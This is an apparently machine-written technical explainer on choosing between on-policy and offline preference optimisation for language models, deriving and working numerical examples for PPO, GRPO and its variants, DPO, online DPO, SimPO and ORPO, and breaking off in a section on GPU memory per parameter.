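# Choosing between on-policy and offline preference optimisation for language models: memory, data collection and exploration

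## The choice and the terms needed to describe it

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model according to judgements of its responses. A person or another model marks the better of two responses, or a program checks whether an answer is correct. Offline methods train on a set of responses fixed before the stage begins. On-policy methods have the model write new responses throughout training and score them as they arrive. Offline training is simpler and cheaper to run, but on-policy training can correct the mistakes the model is currently making.

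### Where the choice arises

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that judgements of responses are often easier to collect than written demonstrations. This is a large part of the case for a third stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses.

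Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the whole sequence to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a model trained on the rankings scored the outputs. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

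Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A *rollout* is a response that the policy generates during training to be scored. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of a model, usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and most methods discourage the policy from drifting far from it.

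Scores can come from a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers often build it by adding a single layer to the fine-tuned model, then train it on *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). For some tasks, the score can come instead from a *verifier*, a program that checks a response, for example by running tests on code. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used an open-source verifier for mathematics that compares the final answer with a known one and treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. No such program exists for a request for advice or a short story, so they used a reward model for open-ended requests.

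### What the training maximises

PPO, GRPO and DPO, three of the most widely used methods, share a starting point. Each aims at a policy that earns a high expected reward without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response that the policy π samples, *r* the score of that response, and β a positive number that the developer sets. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and it equals zero when the two models agree exactly. If the policy is eight times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the logarithm is about 2.08, so with β at 0.1 that response carries a penalty of about 0.21 units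 of reward.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that developers add the penalty because they have only an imperfect model of the true reward, and an unconstrained policy would exploit its errors. The real goal, they say, is the highest true reward with no constraint. Rafailov and colleagues add that without the penalty, a policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer and lose the variety of the model it started from.

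One can write down the solution to this problem exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward, and Z(x) makes the results sum to one. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the optimal policy makes the better response about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed directly. PPO and GRPO therefore approach the solution by sampling, while DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels.

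The same objective works with a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, keeps the formula but replaces the reward model's score with a correctness check. Some developers who use a verifier also drop the KL term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it in mathematical training to encourage exploration, and a flawed reward model is less of a concern when a program compares answers with known solutions. SimPO and ORPO also have no explicit KL term, because these single-model methods hold only the policy in memory and have no reference model to measure drift against.

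### From comparisons to scores

A human comparison says which response is better but not by how much. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and A should win about 73% of comparisons. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95%, and equal rewards give an even chance. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. A developer trains a reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 of 100 labellers pick A, the best-fitting difference is very close to 1.

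Real preferences do not always fit the Bradley-Terry model. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two common failures. People's choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of scores reproduces that. People also differ from one another. If half of the labellers always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, the fitted gap between the two scores is zero, the same as if everyone had chosen at random. DPO has the same problem as PPO with a reward model, because its loss builds in the Bradley-Terry assumption. Training against a verifier avoids the problem because it doesn't use preference comparisons.

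### The loss and the source of the responses

Choosing between DPO and PPO involves two decisions that people often discuss as one. The first is which loss function to use, meaning the formula that turns judged responses into changes in the model's parameters. The second is which model writes the responses, and when. DPO usually runs on fixed data and PPO on fresh samples, so a developer who compares them in their usual forms changes both things at once and cannot tell which one made the difference.

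*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms for the second decision. Training is *on-policy* when the current policy wrote the responses it learns from. Responses by another model, or by an older version of the policy, are *off-policy data*. Training is *offline* when the responses and the judgements on them were complete before it started, whichever model wrote them. Many papers use "online" where others use "on-policy". Strictly, "online" means that responses and feedback both arrive during training, but in practice online and on-policy training nearly always go together.

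A fixed dataset can consist of the starting model's own responses. In the original DPO recipe, two responses per prompt are sampled from the reference model and labelled by people before training. Such data matches the policy at the first update, then less and less as training changes the policy. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish an initial mismatch, which exists when another model generated the data, from a gradual one that training itself produces. To check that the initial mismatch is real, they measured the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to different texts, and it was clearly lower for responses from PaLM 2 S than for GPT-2 Large's own. Practitioners often call a preference set "on-policy data" if the model they are tuning generated part of it, but training on the set is still offline once it is fixed.

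The reverse combination, a DPO loss on fresh samples, is also possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The developer takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, then applies the ordinary DPO loss to that pair before generating again. Guo and colleagues used a large language model as the judge instead of a reward model, and also applied the procedure to two related losses, IPO and SLiC. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two decisions most cleanly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They ran IPO online and offline with the same hyperparameters, changing only the source of the responses.

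| Loss | Responses fixed before training | Responses sampled during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Standard DPO | Online DPO |
| IPO | Standard IPO | Online IPO |
| Supervised loss on correct responses only | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
| PPO and GRPO | Rare | Standard use |

The supervised row of the table comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws answers from the starting model and trains on the correct ones. The online variant draws answers from the current policy instead. On two benchmarks, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two variants performed about equally early in training, but the online one was clearly better later. This timing would be expected if the gradual mismatch caused the difference, though the result comes from a single small model.

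PPO and GRPO are much harder to use offline. Tang and colleagues left PPO out of their experiment because its loss assumes on-policy samples and they saw no clear way to optimise it offline. PPO can still use responses from slightly older versions of the policy. It can take several updates on one batch, with a correction for how the policy has changed since the batch was written, and by convention this still counts as on-policy. *Semi-online* training falls between this and training on a fixed dataset, with the current policy regenerating the responses every *s* updates. Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO with *s* at 1 (fully on-policy), 5, 10, 100 and infinity (offline).

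The choice between on-policy and offline training does not determine who or what judges the responses. A verifier can supply the pairs for DPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues made theirs by matching a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. On-policy training does not necessarily involve new human judgements either. The usual PPO pipeline generates fresh responses but scores them with a reward model trained on comparisons collected earlier. At OpenAI, most of those comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models. Tang and colleagues stress that their online and offline runs used the same preference dataset, so fresh sampling was not certain to have an advantage.

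### How the methods arrived

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Researchers applied it to text in 2019 and 2020, mainly to summaries, and the InstructGPT work of 2022 extended it to general instructions, with PPO as the optimiser. Few groups outside the large laboratories could reproduce that work. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that when DPO appeared in May 2023, most open models described as aligned had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. DPO needed neither a separate reward model nor generation during training, but people took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

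GRPO followed in February 2024. PPO trains a *critic*, a second network that predicts the expected reward from a partial response. GRPO replaces this prediction with the average score of a group of responses to the same question. The GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model whose training labels came from checking answers, although later papers often list *DeepSeekMath* among the systems trained on verifiable rewards.

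*Tulu 3* introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024 and used PPO for it. Pairing it with GRPO became common after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*, a survey from August 2025, reported that most such systems used GRPO, with rewards from unit tests, exact-match answers or, in image segmentation, a threshold on how well two regions overlap. *Chart Specification* (2026) notes extensions to machine translation and computer log analysis.

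Developers were still using DPO in the second half of 2025, when Lambert finds it in Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a variant of DPO on semi-online data before a final round with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* also used preference tuning before verifiable rewards. A developer may therefore be choosing a method for only one of several training stages.

### What a chooser has to settle

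Memory limits can decide the choice early. PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy, whereas SimPO and ORPO need no second model. A team with enough memory for on-policy training must still consider whether it has time to generate responses while the model trains. The choice also depends on what data the team has or can collect, since preference pairs, a good reward model and problems with known answers suit different methods. Exploration is harder to judge in advance. A fixed dataset may contain no good responses to the difficult prompts, and sampling from the policy may almost never produce one either. Much also depends on whether a program can check the answers. If it can, scoring takes few resources and there is no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

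## What PPO, GRPO, DPO and the single-model methods compute in one update

PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO and ORPO all update a language model by weighting the gradients of token log-probabilities. For each token in a response, the training software computes the gradient, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely in its context. It then multiplies the gradient by a weight and takes a small step. A positive weight makes the token more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a demonstration has a weight of 1. *DeepSeekMath* puts DPO, PPO and GRPO in this form, and the later methods SimPO and ORPO also fit it. The methods differ in where the responses and judgements come from and in how the algorithm sets the weight.

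### PPO

In a PPO step, the policy first generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and the software records the probability the policy gave to every token. A reward model or a verifier scores the finished responses. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic predicts the expected reward from each position onward. The software combines these numbers into an advantage for every token, then updates the policy and the critic on the batch, often several times, before discarding it.

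Each token first needs a reward. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes as standard for language models, a token's reward is its share of the KL penalty, −β log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the policy with its current parameters θ. The last token also receives the score of the whole response, so a response's rewards add up to its score minus its KL penalty.

The critic turns these rewards into advantages. Let V_t be its prediction just before token *t*, and r_t the reward of that token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use a formula known as generalised advantage estimation. Without discounting of later rewards, which is the usual choice for language models, it reads:

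$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The term δ_t measures how much the expected reward rose or fell when the policy chose token *t*. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 to control how much later values of δ count towards each token's advantage. Suppose a three-token response scores 1, the KL penalty is negligible, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before the three tokens. The values of δ are then +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8. With λ at 0, these are also the advantages, so the second token's advantage is negative even though the response succeeded. With λ at 1, each advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction before that token, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. A higher λ relies more on the actual score and less on the critic's predictions, which reduces the effect of the critic's errors but makes the advantages vary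 more from sample to sample.

PPO then updates the policy. After the first update on a batch, the policy no longer matches the model that wrote the responses. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by the ratio ρ_t between the token's current probability and its probability at sampling, and it limits how far that ratio can usefully move:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad J_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

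Training maximises J. Here *x* is the prompt, y_t is token *t*, y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2.

If a token has a probability of 0.10 at sampling and a positive advantage, its gradient becomes zero once updates raise its probability to 0.12, because the ratio is then 1.2 and a further rise adds nothing to the objective. If a token with the same starting probability has a negative advantage, its gradient becomes zero once its probability falls to 0.08. The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability has moved in the opposite direction to the one its advantage favours. If updates aimed at other tokens have raised the negative-advantage token's probability to 0.13, the unclipped term is smaller, so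 training still pushes the probability down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without a clip or penalty, the same objective averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far below the random policy. Their networks had two layers of 64 units, so the exact figures are weak evidence about language models, but reusing a batch without such a limit is risky in general. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) finds that the clip also keeps tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the gradient estimate and making it noisy.

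The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. The clip limits movement away from the policy that generated the current batch. That policy is replaced with every new batch, so training can stay within the clip at every step and still end up very far from where it began. The KL penalty applies to the total drift from the reference model.

The critic has its own loss, the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The reward model stays frozen because it provides a fixed target, but the critic has to keep learning because it predicts the rewards the current policy will receive, and these change as the policy does (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*).

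### GRPO

GRPO keeps the clipped step and drops the critic. The policy writes a group of *G* responses to each prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs), and the average score of the group replaces the critic's prediction:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

R_i is the score of response *i*. The original GRPO also divides A_i by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that many later versions omit. Every token in response *i* receives the same advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped expression:

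$$J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big),\qquad J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

Here J_i is the contribution of response *i*, averaged over its |y_i| tokens, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio for its token *t*. D_{i,t} estimates the KL divergence at that token as *u* − log *u* − 1, where *u* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, *u* is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. PPO includes the KL penalty in the rewards, but GRPO subtracts it from the objective, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison within the group. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

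Suppose the policy writes 8 answers to a mathematics problem and a verifier gives 1 to the 3 correct ones and 0 to the other 5. The mean reward is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each incorrect one −0.375. The advantages sum to zero. The original formula also divides them by the standard deviation, 0.484, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77.

If all 8 answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the scores give no gradient. The same happens when all 8 are wrong. A KL term in the objective, if there is one, still has a gradient, but it only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. How often all the answers in a group get the same score depends on how hard the prompts are for the current policy.

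RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the others. In the example, a correct answer is compared with 7 others, 2 of which are correct, so its advantage is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.714. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this advantage always equals the mean-subtracted advantage multiplied by G/(G−1), so the two baselines produce updates that differ only in size.

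### What later versions of GRPO changed

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With scores of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where *p* is the fraction of correct answers. In a group of 8, it is 0.5 when 4 answers are correct, so dividing doubles the advantages. It is about 0.33 when 1 or 7 are correct, so dividing roughly triples them. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the division can multiply advantages by as much as ten in groups of 64 to 128 with a single correct answer.

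*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and removes the division by the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) agrees with the change, arguing that evenly split prompts carry the most information. The case for it is strong for very easy prompts but weaker for very hard ones, where a rare correct answer may be what the policy should learn from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) draws on earlier work to quantify the trade-off. With large groups and no clipping, subtracting only the mean optimises the success rate *p*, while also dividing by the standard deviation optimises 2 arcsin √p. On the second scale, an improvement from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

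Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. In the original formula, each token of a 100-token wrong answer with an advantage of −0.375 has a weight of −0.00375, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer with the same advantage has a weight of −0.000375. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had almost stopped rising, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Some of the growth in response length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore come from the formula. The paper found the same bias in all five open-source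 PPO implementations it examined, even though the PPO objective does not divide by response length.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but uses a token-level loss, which is averaged over all the tokens in a group so each token counts equally whichever response it belongs to. This gives long, correct solutions more influence on the update and penalises long stretches of repetition or gibberish more heavily.

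*DAPO* also raises the upper limit of the clip from 1.2 to 1.28. With the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The clip therefore restricts unlikely tokens most, and in early runs the policy's samples became nearly identical. The lower limit stays at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push some tokens to a probability of zero.

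On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, plain GRPO took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 30% and the full DAPO recipe took it to 50%. The developers added their changes one at a time. The higher clip limit added 2 points, the token-level loss added 1, and replacing all-correct and all-wrong groups added 8. The remaining 9 came from gentler treatment of responses that ran past the length limit. These gains could differ if the changes were added in another order, but they suggest that accuracy depends less on the averaging rule than on having enough groups with both correct and wrong responses. *DAPO* reports that the main benefit of the token-level loss is steadier training.

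Many recipes for reasoning models now omit the KL term too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* justifies this on the grounds that a verifier stays equally accurate as the policy drifts. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, found that training remained stable without the term. But *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) kept the term, with a small coefficient of 0.01, in a run based on the OLMo 2 recipe.

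| Version | Divides by standard deviation | Averages token terms over | KL term | Clip limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Yes | Each response | 0.04 | Symmetric |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant length | None | Symmetric |
| *DAPO* | Yes | All tokens in the group | None | 0.8 and 1.28 |
| *Olmo 3* (2025) | No | All tokens in the batch | None | Upper limit slightly wider |

Even with these changes, the group average is an imperfect baseline. Developers often discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the average of the remaining groups is biased. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. Any group of 8 that survives the filter contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 and a correct answer's advantage is at most 0.875. Measured against the true success rate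 of 0.05, the advantage should be 0.95. The method therefore gives correct answers too little credit on very hard problems and too much on very easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the error but does not remove it.

### Credit for individual tokens

GRPO has no critic, so it cannot assess tokens individually. Suppose one of the five wrong answers in the example is 200 tokens long and reasons correctly until an error at token 150. GRPO gives all 200 tokens an advantage of −0.375, including the 149 before the error. An accurate critic would predict a high reward up to token 149 and a low one afterwards, and with λ below 1 much of the penalty would fall near the error. GRPO can still learn that the early steps were sound, because similar steps receive positive advantages in the correct answers. But it has to average over many samples, and each sample gives a noisier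 signal than it would with a good critic. Besta and colleagues list finer credit assignment and lower variance as benefits of PPO.

A good critic is hard to train, though. *DeepSeekMath* notes that usually only the last token receives a score, so the critic has to learn predictions for every earlier position from that one number. If those predictions are wrong, PPO assigns credit to tokens incorrectly. Besta and colleagues describe VAPO, a PPO variant for reasoning, which trains the critic in advance to reduce this problem.

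GRPO can also assign credit more finely if the developer has a model that scores each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* normalised these step scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps ending at or after that token, so earlier tokens are credited for more of the solution. This requires a reward model that can score partial work, which is harder to train than one that scores final answers.

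Response-level credit also raises a theoretical problem. Lanchantin and colleagues observe that the proof behind PPO's token-by-token ratio requires an advantage for each token, which GRPO does not have. They avoided the problem by making only one update per batch, when the ratio is 1 and needs no justification.

### DPO

The derivation of DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β} / Z(x). To see why this policy is the best possible, rewrite the objective for a single prompt in terms of it:

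$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the maximum.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution around. PPO starts from a reward and looks for the policy. They took the policy as the unknown and asked what reward it would be optimal for. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

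$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

This formula still contains Z(x), the sum over every possible response that no one can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), because Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, and the subtraction removes it:

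$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

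Here h(y) is the log-ratio of a response y, which is the log of how many times more likely y is under the policy than under the reference model.

In a DPO update, the policy and the reference model each compute the log-probabilities of the two stored responses. These four numbers go into the loss, and a gradient step updates the policy's parameters to reduce it.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. The policy's implied probability that the chosen response is better is σ(0.5), about 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622, about 0.474.

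The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β times σ(−0.5), where σ(−0.5) is about 0.378. The σ factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. It approaches 0 for pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin and 1 for pairs that it ranks badly wrong, so training concentrates on the policy's mistakes. When Rafailov and colleagues raised chosen and lowered rejected log-probabilities without this weight on a summarisation task, the model repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

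"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" uses a default β of 0.1, and 0.5 for summarisation. Values from other recipes may not be comparable. The OLMo 2 recipe sets β to 5, but first divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. For a 200-token response with a log-ratio of 2, this gives 0.01 per token, or 0.05 after multiplying by 5, which is less than the 0.2 from ordinary DPO with β at 0.1.

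DPO lacks a direct link between its loss and the reward. PPO and GRPO follow a noisy estimate of how the expected reward changes with the parameters. DPO's loss has no such sampling noise, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical guarantee on how much lowering it will raise the expected reward. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they are −4 and −9 instead of +2 and −3, the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474, but the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which do not enter the loss.

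DPO assigns credit as coarsely as GRPO does. Every token in the chosen response gets the same positive weight, and every token in the rejected response gets a negative weight of the same size. If the two responses begin with the same words, their gradients cancel over those words, so only the tokens from the first difference onward contribute to the update.

### Online DPO

Online DPO computes the same loss and gradient as offline DPO, but on pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated and a scorer has just ranked. If the policy shifts probability onto poor responses, those responses can then appear as the rejected ones in later pairs.

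In the example with 3 correct answers out of 8, there are 15 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Training online DPO on one of these pairs uses two answers and ignores six, whereas GRPO learns from all eight. Online DPO also uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model gives the best response 4.0 and the worst 3.9, the pair has the same effect as one scored 4.0 and 0.5. In GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the narrow gap would produce tiny advantages. Neither method can learn from the scores when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. Online DPO then has no pair to form, and Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the prompt.

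The developer must also decide whether to update the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some runs and, in others, replaced it with a newer copy whenever they updated the model that generates responses. If a fully online run replaces it at every step, both log-ratios are zero at each update, so every pair has a weight of 0.5.

### SimPO

SimPO removes the reference model from the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted to save memory and computation, but they also saw a mismatch in DPO. A model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model involved, while DPO trains the ratio between the two. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO trains that average directly:

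$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Dividing by length is necessary because every additional token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −160 and −100, so the rejected response has a much higher total even though its tokens are less likely on average. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, the model wrote longer and worse responses.

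The margin γ is how much higher the chosen response should score than the rejected one. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the chosen and rejected responses in the example score −1.6 and −2.0. The gap of 0.4 is 0.6 short of the margin, which gives a loss of about 1.04 and a gradient factor of about 0.65. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51 and the factor 0.40. The margin therefore increases the gradient from pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, and they found that quality falls again when γ is too large.

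In DPO, β sets how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to the starting model, but in SimPO it only scales the gap between the two responses' scores, and nothing in the loss limits drift. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large models to prevent damage. Divergence from the starting model stayed low in their experiments, but this result applies to their settings, so a developer who trains for longer or on narrower data would have to measure drift separately.

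### ORPO

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a weakness of the supervised loss. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses alone, and the probability of the rejected responses rose as well, because the two kinds share much of their vocabulary and style. Their loss adds a penalty for this:

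$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=L_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

L_SFT is the usual supervised loss on the chosen response, the average negative log-probability of its tokens. P(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability of a response's tokens, roughly the probability of a typical token in it. The weight λ is unrelated to the λ in PPO.

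P is about 0.449 for the chosen response in the SimPO example and 0.368 for the rejected one. Their odds are 0.816 and 0.582, a ratio of about 1.40, which makes the preference term about 0.54. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. With λ at 0.1, the preference term adds about 0.05 to a supervised loss of 0.8, so ORPO remains close to ordinary fine-tuning with a mild push away from rejected responses.

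The odds also affect the size of that push, because the gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of log P divided by 1 − P. The multiplier, 1/(1 − P), is close to 1 for an unlikely response and grows as P approaches 1, so the preference term acts more strongly on rejected responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Hong and colleagues describe the opposite effect, with the gradient amplified when P is low.

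ORPO has no reference model either, but its supervised term partly compensates by keeping the policy close to the chosen responses. Because this term ties the policy to the dataset rather than to the original model, it does not directly protect abilities that the chosen responses never exercise. The quality of those responses also matters more than in DPO or SimPO, because ORPO trains the model to reproduce them, while the other two methods need them only to be better than the rejected ones.

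## How much GPU memory each method needs

To estimate how much memory a method needs, count the models it keeps loaded and separate those it trains from those it only runs. In the usual setup, mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser, a trained model takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, for the computation itself | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 |
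| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

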